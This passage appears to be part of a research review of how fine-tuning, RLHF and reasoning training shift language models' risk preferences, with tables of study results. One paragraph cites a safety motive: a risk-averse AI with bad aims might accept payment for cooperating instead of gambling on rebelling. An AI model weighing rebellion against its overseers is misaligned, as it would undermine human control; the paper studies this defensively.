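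That may be right, but a model stuck on one answer would produce the same result. The harmless-only version still responded strongly to instructions, staking 9.00 dollars when told to be a risk lover and 0.10 when told to be risk averse. The fully tuned Mistral also seems to have lost some ability. Its score fell from 33% to 10% on riddles and from 70% to 17% on judging a text's sentiment. Ouyang and colleagues mention the drop in sentiment as an exception to their finding that abilities barely changed. For this model, that drop makes the claim about risk preferences less secure.

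### What "2 to 8%" means

The headline result is that a 10% increase in ethics reduces risk appetite by 2 to 8%. Both percentages need some unpacking.

"Ethics" is the share of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty questions that a model answers correctly, and a 10% increase means ten percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues estimated how the change in risk taking varied with the change in this score across the five models. A ten-percentage-point increase was associated with decreases of $0.81 in the stake, 0.45 points in the self-rating, 0.51 steps in the choice of coin flip and 0.26 points in the amount in the fund.

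The 8% is a fall of $0.81 in the amount staked, as a share of the $10 available. The same fall is about 14% of the $5.65 that the untuned Mistral staked.

These estimates use between 2,100 and 2,500 answers per task, but only five values for the change in ethics score, one for each model. The slope is therefore a comparison of five models, which also differ in size, developer and earlier training. Averaged over the three kinds of question, Mistral's score rose by 47 points, Llama's by 37, Qwen's by 20 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 11, while GPT-4o's fell by 2. Ouyang and colleagues grouped their standard errors by model, but five groups are too few for this to be reliable. The study by Bini and colleagues has the same problem.

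A bigger problem is that the experiment has no control for the content of the tuning questions. The researchers compared each tuned model with its untuned version, but they did not tune any model on 178 ordinary questions, such as questions about cooking. The experiment therefore shows that the tuning changed behaviour, but not that the ethical content was responsible. Ouyang and colleagues did address one simple alternative, that the word "risk" in some of the harmlessness questions caused the change. The helpfulness and honesty questions don't contain the word, and tuning on those also lowered the stakes.

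Tuning a model on the *bad* answers in the same dataset would be a good test of whether ethical content causes the caution. If it does, that model should become bolder, or at least not more cautious. If that model also started staking nothing, the fine-tuning itself would be the likelier cause.

### The effect on investment forecasts

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the tuning affects a more practical task. They gave the Mistral versions transcripts of large American firms' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019, in which managers discuss results with investors. Each version judged how the firm planned to change its capital spending over the next year. "Increase substantially" scored 1, "decrease substantially" scored −1, and both "no change" and "no information is provided" scored 0.

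The average score was 0.124 for the untuned model, 0.050 for the version tuned to be harmless, 0.043 for the helpful one and 0.009 for the honest one. The version tuned on all three qualities averaged 0.001, and at least half of its scores were exactly zero. With a smaller set of transcripts, the other four models' scores also moved close to zero after tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution that could lead firms to invest too little. But the model is judging what a text implies about someone else's plans, not choosing between a safe and a risky option. The researchers cut each transcript into short pieces, many of which presumably don't mention capital spending. A model that had become more careful about unsupported claims would answer "no information is provided" more often, which would also make its average fall towards zero. Reporting that answer separately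 from "no change" would help to distinguish this carefulness from risk aversion.

The forecasts from the three single-quality versions were more strongly related to firms' later spending than those of the untuned model. The relationship for the fully tuned version was not statistically significant. Even the better forecasts added little. The regressions explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version supplied the score, so nearly all of their explanatory power came from the other information about the firms.

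### How close this is to laboratory training

Supervised tuning of this kind resembles the first stage of the usual RLHF process, as Ouyang and colleagues note, but it leaves out the preference judgements that follow. The experiment also used very few examples. Tulu 2, an open dataset for instruction tuning, has about 350,000, nearly 2,000 times as many. Developers had already tuned the "base" models in the experiment, so the results show the effect of adding a little more supervised tuning.

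More realistic training could have a larger or smaller effect. Laboratories train on many kinds of task at once, which may stop a model from getting stuck on one cautious answer. OpenAI's models moved towards risk neutrality over several generations, so if their preference training pushed them towards caution, something else outweighed it. Anthropic's preference training could explain why Claude Opus 5 is still risk averse, but there are no public checkpoints to test this on.

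Preference training doesn't inherently favour caution. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used DPO to train models to choose according to each of six utility functions, one of them strongly risk seeking. On new questions, the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the target function between 91% and 98% of the time, with the highest agreement for the risk-seeking function. Showing the model up to 40 example choices in the prompt instead of training it did not work. Buchanan and Foster also found that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk. So the effect of a laboratory's preference training should depend on which answers its data reward.

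### Comparing base models with assistants

Wang, Li and Chen also compared base models with their finished assistants, using a 13-item personal finance questionnaire on which higher scores mean more tolerance of risk. The assistants were slightly more cautious in both model families. The score fell from 27.76 to 25.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.92 to 22.72 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper describes all of these scores as risk neutral because they fall in or near the "average" band, which runs from 23 to 28. But that band describes typical people, who are usually risk averse. One item offers a choice of $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A risk-neutral chooser would take the 5% chance, because its expected value is $5,000, compared with $1,000 for the certain option and $2,500 for each of the other two. That choice earns the highest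 score for risk tolerance.

Prompts changed the scores far more than tuning did. The Llama assistant scored 42.15 when prompted to act as an aggressive investor and 14.69 when prompted to act as a cautious one, while the base model scored 31.16 and 21.36. The assistant was much better at adopting the requested attitude to risk, which is the opposite of the fixed caution that Ouyang and colleagues found in their fully tuned Mistral.

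Tuning also made the models' choices more predictable. Wang, Li and Chen asked the models to choose between thousands of pairs of gambles and fitted a range of utility functions to the answers. The best function predicted 69.6% of the base Llama model's choices and 93.9% of the assistant's. For Qwen, the figure rose from 74.9% to 82.7%. Random guessing would predict about half. The assistants may have more settled preferences, or the base models may be harder to predict because they often misunderstand the format. The researchers also used different prompts for the two kinds of model, which may explain part of the difference.

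The paper's abstract also reports that "RLHF-aligned" models fit utility functions poorly, but that label is misleading. The two models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The paper doesn't mention RLHF in its description of either model. It does describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the "instruction-tuned" group, as trained to align with human preferences. The poor fit is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, and the change from base model to assistant probably combines instruction tuning with preference training.

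### Older evidence on RLHF and human biases

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 early models on a set of psychology experiments. It measured risk taking with a game in which each pump of a balloon earns a reward but may burst it, losing everything. Most of the well-known models either never took a risk or always risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version, which had RLHF and conversational tuning, behaved in opposite ways but earned the same score.

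Across the ten behavioural measures, models with RLHF were about 12% closer to human behaviour than models without it. Larger models performed better overall, but the researchers don't report a clear effect of size on risk taking. Proprietary models took more risks than open ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the hidden instructions that companies often add to prompts to make these models more cautious. Nearly all the proprietary models also had RLHF or a variant that uses AI feedback, so the result doesn't support the simple claim that preference training makes models more risk averse.

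The same two Llama models differed in patience. The base model preferred smaller, earlier rewards, while the chat version was much more willing to wait. Such comparisons are rare, and one pair of models can't establish a general effect. The chat version also had conversational tuning, which may explain some of the difference.

Other work concerns the certainty effect, a human habit that is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Offered a 20% chance of 4,000 dollars or a 25% chance of 3,000, people tend to prefer the chance of 4,000. Offered an 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000, they tend to take the sure sum. The second pair multiplies both probabilities by four, so someone who follows expected utility should choose the same prize both times. The effect therefore doesn't appear in a risk-neutral chooser, who takes the 4,000 gamble both times, or in the square-root chooser, who takes the 3,000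 option both times.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) scored models by how much more often they chose the 3,000 option when it became certain. OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a successor trained with RLHF scored 0.67. Mistral rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. T5, an older Google model, rose from 0.09 to 0.17, but the difference was not significant.

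The rise from 0.24 to 0.67 looks like an effect of RLHF, but OpenAI did not publish exactly how those two models differed. The score also depended on the prompt. Adding one unrelated example to show the format lowered the 0.67 to 0.43, and GPT-4 scored 0.20 under the same conditions. For the base version of Mistral, format examples raised the score from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. That base model may already have had the tendency, and tuning may mainly have made it easier to elicit.

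*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tested this idea by swapping the tuning data of two base models, an early Olmo model and T5. Olmo's score had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13 after its usual instruction tuning, meaning that certainty made the 3,000 option slightly less popular, while T5's had risen. After the swap, most versions built on Olmo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones. The test covered only instruction tuning, but it suggests that the same later training can affect base models differently, which is another reason not to apply one slope to all five models that Ouyang and colleagues tuned.

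### Three explanations of trained caution

If a model acts more cautiously after preference training, its attitude to risk may have changed. In that case, it would still give up a sure sum for a good enough gamble, but the gamble would have to be better than before. Its certainty equivalents would fall measurably, and the change should carry over to gambles in other formats.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to give prudent advice. People who rate answers about savings probably prefer advice to diversify over advice to bet everything. A model could learn this and apply it whenever a question sounds like personal finance, without being cautious about tokens in a game. The survey by Ouyang and colleagues offers weak evidence for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro staked 9.56, 3.39 and 4.44 dollars respectively on the bet, yet all three put between 67% and 70% of their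 money in the share fund. That is close to what a conventional adviser might suggest for a balanced portfolio. The Mistral version tuned only on helpfulness also moved to 69% in the share fund.

The model may also be refusing to gamble because it has learned to treat betting as harmful or to avoid stating a preference. In that case, improving the odds would make no difference. The fully tuned Mistral's stakes of zero fit this explanation better than the other two. Ouyang and colleagues also note that tuned models were more reluctant to give a specific level of risk, so the researchers ran each task 500 times. They still obtained only 2,131 usable stakes from 2,500 attempts.

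These explanations can all be true of the same model, but they predict different answers when the odds, the format or whose money is at stake changes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to be risk averse, then tested them under several of these changes. Their motive was safety, since a risk-averse AI with bad aims might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating rather than gamble on rebelling.

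Dhoot and colleagues aimed for a specific degree of risk aversion. The model should value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, a risk premium of $12. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, so a model that refused every gamble would fail. In one method, they wrote a short description of a risk-averse character and trained the model to answer as it would with that description in its prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies on example answers or with DPO, using questions in the same format as the main test.

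The copies trained with DPO or on example answers did well in that format but often failed outside it. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and let the models divide a budget freely, these copies often repeated their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble. They had learned how to answer one type of question, and their caution did not carry over to the new format. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained copies made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases across four altered formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the alternatives. On the two Gemma models, the alternatives did as well or better.

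Character training didn't always produce the intended degree of caution, either. The larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question close to the point where it should have been indifferent. In the Gemma models, the trained caution carried over strongly to gambles over computing time, but more weakly to gambles with lives or another user's money. If the models had learned to act like financial advisers, the opposite would be expected, since an adviser should be most careful with other people's money. All four models also came to favor short-term rewards more, so training that targets risk can change patience too.

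## Does reasoning training make models risk neutral?

When a gamble's odds are clearly stated, models with reasoning training choose almost exactly according to expected value, while otherwise similar models often don't. Models with reasoning training also usually work through a question before answering, and in small open models most of the effect seems to depend on this step. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the newest OpenAI models stay close to risk neutrality even when they answer directly.

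### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

The main evidence comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, in which Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave the same choices to twenty models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were well-known ones from large developers, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven were smaller open models, and the other six were checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3.

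All the questions came from three pairs of options.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains, in which the other option was better on average. Ge and colleagues showed the options in both orders and used three instructions about whether to explain the answer. They presented the gambles either with stated odds or as lists of past payoffs. This made 324 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times.

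For each prompt, the researchers recorded the share of times each model picked a given option. They then correlated each model's shares with those of the other models, the human participants and a hypothetical chooser that always maximises expected value.

The models fell into two groups. Those the researchers call reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser. Those they call conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. The correlation between two models was usually about 0.9 if they were from the same group and 0.6 or less if they were not. Changing the opening words of the prompt did not remove the gap.

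Human choices correlated only 0.14 with those of the expected-value maximiser. Ge and colleagues say this is probably because they chose gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value, so the figure doesn't describe human choices in general. Among the conversational models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human choices best, with a correlation of only 0.42.

### Attitude to risk and decisiveness

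A model may depart from expected value because it is risk averse, misjudges probabilities or chooses erratically. A correlation can't distinguish these causes, so Ge and colleagues fitted a formula with four adjustable numbers to each model's choices.

The formula gives a gain of x the value x^α and a loss of x the value −x^α. As before, an α below 1 means risk aversion over gains. It then replaces each probability p with a weight:

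w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. The formula combines values and weights into a total for each option, U, and predicts how often the model picks option A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(U_A − U_B)))

Here d is decisiveness. If A is worth 0.01 more than B, a chooser with d = 100 picks A about 73% of the time, and one with d = 1,000 almost always picks it. Ge and colleagues estimated d separately for gains and losses and capped it at 1,000. The table gives their estimates for gambles with stated odds.

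| Chooser | α | γ | d for gains | d for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek Chat (conversational) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
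| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

The values of α are similar in both groups, and people fall in the same range. Decisiveness is several times higher in the reasoning models. At face value, reasoning makes a model act more firmly on its attitude to risk without changing that attitude.

However, the estimates of α are much less informative than they look, because three pairs of options can't determine α precisely. A chooser that values an amount x at x^0.75 would value the 50% chance of 20 tokens the same as about 7.9 tokens for certain, a risk premium of 21%. Yet if it takes probabilities at face value, it picks the option with the higher expected value in all six questions with stated odds, as does any chooser with an α between about 0.73 and 1.24.

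The best estimate of α for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, which is outside its 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. This can happen because two very different settings, one implying risk aversion and the other risk seeking, predict the same six choices: an α of 0.87 with a γ of 0.81, and an α of 1.33 with a γ of 1.16. For people, α also changes with the formula, from 0.87 in this version to 0.04 in a more standard one. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as precise estimates.

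The difference in decisiveness is better supported, but a low d doesn't always mean that a model answers at random. The formula leaves out the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would have a d close to zero despite being completely predictable. Order strongly affected the conversational models' answers, as did switching from gains to losses and asking for an explanation. These models also tended to repeat their answer when given the same prompt again. Their low d therefore seems to come largely from responding to things other than the payoffs.

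The reasoning models were almost unaffected by order, by gains and losses or by requests for an explanation. People were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones in how they responded to order and to gains and losses.

### Pairs of open models

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than reasoning training, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models that come in both a conversational version and a version trained for reasoning or mathematics. The table shows decisiveness on gambles with stated odds.

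| Model | Conversational version: gains / losses | Reasoning or maths version: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

In all three pairs, the reasoning or maths version was far more decisive and far closer to the expected-value maximiser. This was true even for Qwen2.5, where that version specialises in mathematics and isn't a general reasoning model. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups.

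One of the three pairs is largely a test of multiplication. Its options are worth 33 and 32.64 on average, a difference of about 1%, and few choosers would see which is better without working it out. Only one pair offers a certain amount, which most directly tests whether a model will accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk. A perfect score on these questions may therefore show good arithmetic more than indifference to risk. Wang, Li and Chen also found that the choices of a closely related maths model fit utility functions poorly across thousands of gambles, which is another reason not to generalise from six questions.

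To test for sampling error, Ge and colleagues simulated new sets of answers 1,000 times and found the same two groups (p < 0.001). The result is therefore unlikely to come from chance variation in the answers to these questions, but the test can't show that the models would also form two groups on different gambles.

The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on training. Larger open models were generally closer both to the expected-value maximiser and to people. But the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models also come from different generations, so size may not explain the differences between them. The cleanest comparison is between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Think versions of Olmo 3, but both were almost perfect on stated odds, which left little room for size to help.

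### Which stage of Olmo 3's training matters?

The Olmo 3 checkpoints should show the stage at which the two kinds of model diverge. Ge and colleagues tested them after supervised training, after DPO and after the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The table gives decisiveness after each stage.

| Checkpoint | Stated odds: gains / losses | Lists of past payoffs: gains / losses |
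|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, after supervised training | 309 / 130 | 1.4 / 0.01 |
| 7B Instruct, after DPO | 320 / 142 | 2.9 / 0.07 |
| 7B Instruct, final | 215 / 121 | 4.8 / 1.3 |
| 7B Think, after supervised training | 1,000 / 509 | 22 / 11 |
| 7B Think, after DPO | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| 7B Think, final | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| 32B Think, after supervised training | 1,000 / 1,000 | 418 / 355 |
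| 32B Think, after DPO | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 563 |
| 32B Think, final | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 235 |

When the odds are stated, the Think and Instruct models already differ in their attitude to risk after supervised training, and the later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, change little. Ge and colleagues report no systematic effect of either later stage and suggest that supervised training on worked examples may be the main source of the difference.

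This reading of the stated-odds results is reasonable, but they couldn't have shown much benefit from the later training stages, because the 32B Think model already followed expected value almost perfectly after supervised training and its decisiveness was at the cap. Reinforcement learning might have had a large effect on a model that was still making mistakes.

DPO looks more important for the lists of past payoffs, which are harder. Decisiveness for gains rose at the DPO stage in all three lines of training, from 22 to 1,000 in the 7B Think model. The estimates of α, which measures attitude to risk, show no such pattern. In the 7B Think model, α rose from 0.78 to 0.98 and then fell to 0.73. The claim of no systematic effect is therefore better supported for attitude to risk than for decisiveness.

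The way the Allen Institute built the two 7B models also complicates the explanation. The Instruct model's supervised training started from the Think checkpoint, which had already learned from the reasoning examples. Its decisiveness on stated gains then fell from 1,000 to 309. If the reasoning examples had created a preference for expected value, the next round of supervised training removed much of it. The Instruct model may instead still have been able to find the better option but had learned to answer without working it out.

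Ge and colleagues didn't test the base model, so it isn't clear how much the first round of supervised training changed the model's attitude to risk. They also left out the RL-Zero line of Olmo 3, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. If those models also became close to risk-neutral, supervised examples would not be necessary for the shift.

### Reasoning training or working before the answer

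*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning before answering by testing small Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off.

The models chose between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. The prompts for these choices contained no instruction to maximise money.

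With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became better on average. Its estimated α was close to 1, and it weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities. The models without thinking often responded only weakly to the difference in expected value. In some cases, they gambled nearly as often when the gamble was worse as when it was better. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions differed in a similar way.

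This is better evidence of risk neutrality than a perfect score on Ge and colleagues' six questions. The chooser that values x at x^0.75 would pass all six, but it would refuse nearly all of the favourable gambles here, because a 15% advantage rarely makes up for the risk it sees in them.

Tak and colleagues also offered coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between 5 and 14 dollars. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models weighted gains and losses about equally. For several models without thinking, the fitted formula implied that a larger loss made the gamble *more* attractive. The researchers reasonably interpret this as a failure to understand the task rather than a preference for losses.

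These results suggest that reasoning training isn't enough to make a small model risk neutral if the model can't use the reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano was risk averse on the token gamble with its built-in reasoning off, which would also fit this explanation.

The older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when they explained their answer before giving it, and also when all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt instead of separate prompts. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

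This seems likely for the explanations, but the joint list result could have a simpler cause. The sure amounts ran from 5 to 15, so the middle was 10, which is also the gamble's expected value. A model that switched near the middle would look risk-neutral without calculating anything. Mikaelson and colleagues say that in their general method they show amounts one at a time, partly so that models can't use the range as a guide.

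GPT-5.6's near-neutral average is harder to attribute solely to explaining before answering. That average, a certainty equivalent of 9.49, covers both direct answers and answers that followed an explanation. If the direct answers had been clearly risk averse, the others would have had to be about equally risk seeking to produce it. GPT-5.6 seems much more likely to have been close to neutral in both conditions.

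That doesn't show that reasoning training was the cause. Half of 20 is easy to calculate, and a strong model may not need to write out the steps. A useful test would turn off written reasoning and make the arithmetic harder, for example by offering a 37% chance of 83 tokens against sure amounts near 31. If GPT-5.6 then made mistakes in both directions, its risk neutrality would seem to depend on being able to do the calculation. If it moved towards the sure amount, that would suggest an underlying caution that the calculation normally overrides.

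Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without letting them write out their reasoning, and found all of them risk averse. This fits the idea that written reasoning makes models more risk neutral, but the task may also explain the result. The models were choosing investments, and much of the writing about investing in their training data recommends avoiding unnecessary risk.

Working through a choice doesn't guarantee risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was risk averse in many of the tests of frontier models, even though it ran with its default reasoning setting. In some of its explanations, it worked out that the gamble was better on average, then gave reasons for refusing it.

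Ge and colleagues compared three instructions about explanations, which test something slightly different from the effect of working through a problem before choosing. One asked for only "A" or "B", another for the choice plus a brief sentence of explanation, and the third for the choice plus a brief mathematical explanation. A conversational model that follows either of the last two in the order given states its choice before the explanation, so the explanation can't have helped it choose.

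Most models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none, but a mathematical explanation often left them further from it than the single sentence did. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, moved away from expected value with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think changed significantly when asked for a mathematical explanation.

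Ge and colleagues suggest that asking conversational models for mathematics may make them wordier without making them better at it. They acknowledge that the order of choice and explanation could matter just as much. Asking for the same explanations before the choice would show whether the order matters.

### When the model has to work out the odds

Researchers can also present a gamble as a list of past outcomes, without stating the probabilities. For example, a model might see 20 payoffs, of which 15 are 100 and five are zero. Ge and colleagues generated lists of 20 and 100 payoffs from each of their gambles and asked the models to choose between two lists.

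All the frontier models moved away from maximising expected value and towards the human choices. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models changed a lot. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value when they saw lists.

For the frontier reasoning models, these questions also measure attitude to risk more precisely than six fixed questions can, because random draws produce many different combinations of payoffs. The estimates of α were 1.01 for GPT-5.1, 0.99 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.98 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with narrow intervals. These estimates support risk neutrality more strongly than any of the stated-odds results.

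Estimates of α for the conversational models ranged from 0.83 to 1.57, but the formula predicted these models' choices poorly, and their decisiveness never exceeded 39. Gemini 2.5 Flash's α of 1.57 therefore does not show that it likes risk.

Reasoning training protected the open models less. On lists, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's decisiveness fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.8 for losses, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking's stayed high, at 668 for gains and 585 for losses. Nearly all the open models, including the reasoning ones, moved well away from expected value, but the 30B and 32B models ended up closer to it than the 7B ones. This is the study's clearest sign that size matters, although the models compared also come from different Qwen generations.

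The length of the lists doesn't seem to be the problem. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20, and even the longer lists fill only a small part of these models' context windows.

Counting errors are a more plausible explanation. In a list of 20 payoffs, one extra win of 100 raises the average by 5. The true averages of the closest pair differ by only 0.36, so chance largely determines which list has the higher average, and miscounting by one win can easily reverse the comparison. A risk-neutral model that counts badly would often appear to choose against expected value. But miscounting doesn't obviously explain why the conversational models' choices also became more like people's.

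Asking each model to state the average of each list after it chose would help separate the two explanations. If a model gave the wrong averages but chose the option its own figures favoured, the problem would be counting. If it gave the right averages and still chose the worse list, something else would be influencing the choice.

### Unknown odds and the prices of mugs

Reasoning has much less effect on some choices that calculating averages can't settle. One example is a type of urn puzzle that Bini and colleagues also used. In Tak and colleagues' version, drawing a red ball wins a prize, and the choice is between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture.

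Most models chose the urn with known odds nearly every time, far more consistently than people usually do. Qwen3-4B did so even with thinking on. Olmo 3 Instruct seemed to have no preference, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. A risk-neutral chooser may pick either urn, so the result is consistent with the models' risk neutrality elsewhere. But reasoning didn't make them indifferent between the two urns.

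Models are more clearly inconsistent when they set prices. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an ordinary object, such as a mug, and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually ask for more than they would pay, which is known as the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, did the opposite, with an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. The other models also set lower prices for selling than for buying.

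The models may have set low selling prices because they took a sale to mean that the owner wanted to get rid of the object. Tak and colleagues tested this with two new descriptions of the sale. Qwen3-4B asked for an average of $3.84 when the owner wanted to get rid of the object and $4.13 when someone had offered to buy an unexpected gift. Both prices were still far below what the model would pay for the object. They suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to ask for a price that seems fair instead of the highest price they could get.

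The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested gave much the same answers whether a gamble involved gains or losses, but those questions included probabilities and amounts that the models could multiply. The mug has no stated value, which leaves more room for the wording to affect the answer.

### When the prompt asks for someone else's attitude

A reasoning model can also stop being risk neutral when a prompt gives it a different role. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, with thinking on, to pretend to be afraid, and it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worse on average. In its written reasoning on other questions, it treated the emotion as part of the task and considered what a frightened person would choose.

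The researchers also tried to induce fear without mentioning it, by adding a pattern associated with fearful text to the model's internal activity. The model became more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the gamble improved. Telling the model to act afraid had a much larger effect. The thinking models therefore seem to be risk neutral unless told to act otherwise.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) also asked models to answer as other people. They tested GPT-4o, a conversational model, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. For each person in four real surveys, they gave the models the person's age, sex, education, income and city, then asked the lottery questions that the person had answered.

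Song and colleagues measured risk aversion with a number r, which equals 1 − α when r is below 1. An r of 0 means risk neutrality, and the chooser who values money at its square root has an r of 0.5. The table gives the average values of r for prompts in English.

| City | Participants | People's r | GPT-4o's r | o1-mini's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
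| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney questions offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which is worth 10.25 on average. Someone with the Sydney participants' average r would accept as little as about 7.3 for certain instead. Someone with o1-mini's r would accept about 5.6, and someone with GPT-4o's r would accept only about 1.7.

The reasoning model, o1-mini, was less risk averse than GPT-4o in every city, although the difference in Dhaka was not statistically significant. It was still far from risk neutral in most cities. Song and colleagues describe both models as generally more risk averse than people, but in Hong Kong o1-mini was less risk averse than the participants.

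This comparison can't show how reasoning training affects a model's own attitude to risk, because a model that imitated the participants well would match their risk aversion rather than choose by expected value. The prompt also makes the results harder to interpret. It told the models to pay particular attention to differences in expected value but to give only their final choice, so GPT-4o had to answer without writing out its reasoning, while o1-mini could reason before it replied.

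The effect of language is more informative because the role stays the same. When Song and colleagues translated the Nanjing prompts into Chinese, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.357 to 0.951, while o1-mini's rose only from 0.229 to 0.250. In the Hong Kong survey, though, o1-mini's r changed more, falling from 0.509 to 0.390, while GPT-4o's rose from 1.620 to 1.654.

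## Does the move towards risk neutrality survive higher stakes and realistic settings?

The move towards risk neutrality only partly survives. Several recent models that choose almost exactly by expected value in a game for 20 tokens become risk averse when a gamble is worth millions of dollars. In realistic scenarios, most of them still follow expected value closely, except when they manage a pension fund. Claude Opus 5 departs from it much more often. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who used only hypothetical gambles with even odds, so it doesn't cover small chances of a disaster or a windfall.

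### From 10 dollars to 10 million

The gambles in the stakes experiment pay either 0.5 or 1.5 times their expected value. A gamble worth 10 dollars on average pays 5 or 15 dollars, and one worth 10 million pays 5 or 15 million. The researchers compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts between its two outcomes, 50 times each. Because the lower outcome is half the expected value, the risk premium can't exceed 50% of expected value.

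| Model | Premium at 10 dollars | Premium at 10 million dollars | Sure sum equal in value to the largest gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero | About 10 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero | About 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | 9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | 8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | 8.5 million |
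| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% | 7.6 million |

The prompt gives the gamble's expected value, so miscalculating it can't explain why four of the models became more cautious. Nor can the spacing of the sure amounts, which are only 2.5% of expected value apart. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative because GPT-5.6, the last model in the OpenAI panel, was perfectly risk neutral there. In this test, Sol was still neutral at $10 but not at $10 million.

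A premium that rises with the stakes can be coherent. A chooser that values winnings at their square root gives up 6.7% of expected value on each of these gambles, large or small. But if the same chooser already has 100,000 dollars and applies the square root to its total wealth, its premium is practically zero at 10 dollars and about 6.6% at 10 million, which is not far from GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

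Wealth can't explain the premiums at low stakes, though. Sonnet 5 gave up about a dollar to avoid a gamble that paid 5 dollars more or less than its average. Nobody with ordinary savings and a smooth utility curve would pay that much.

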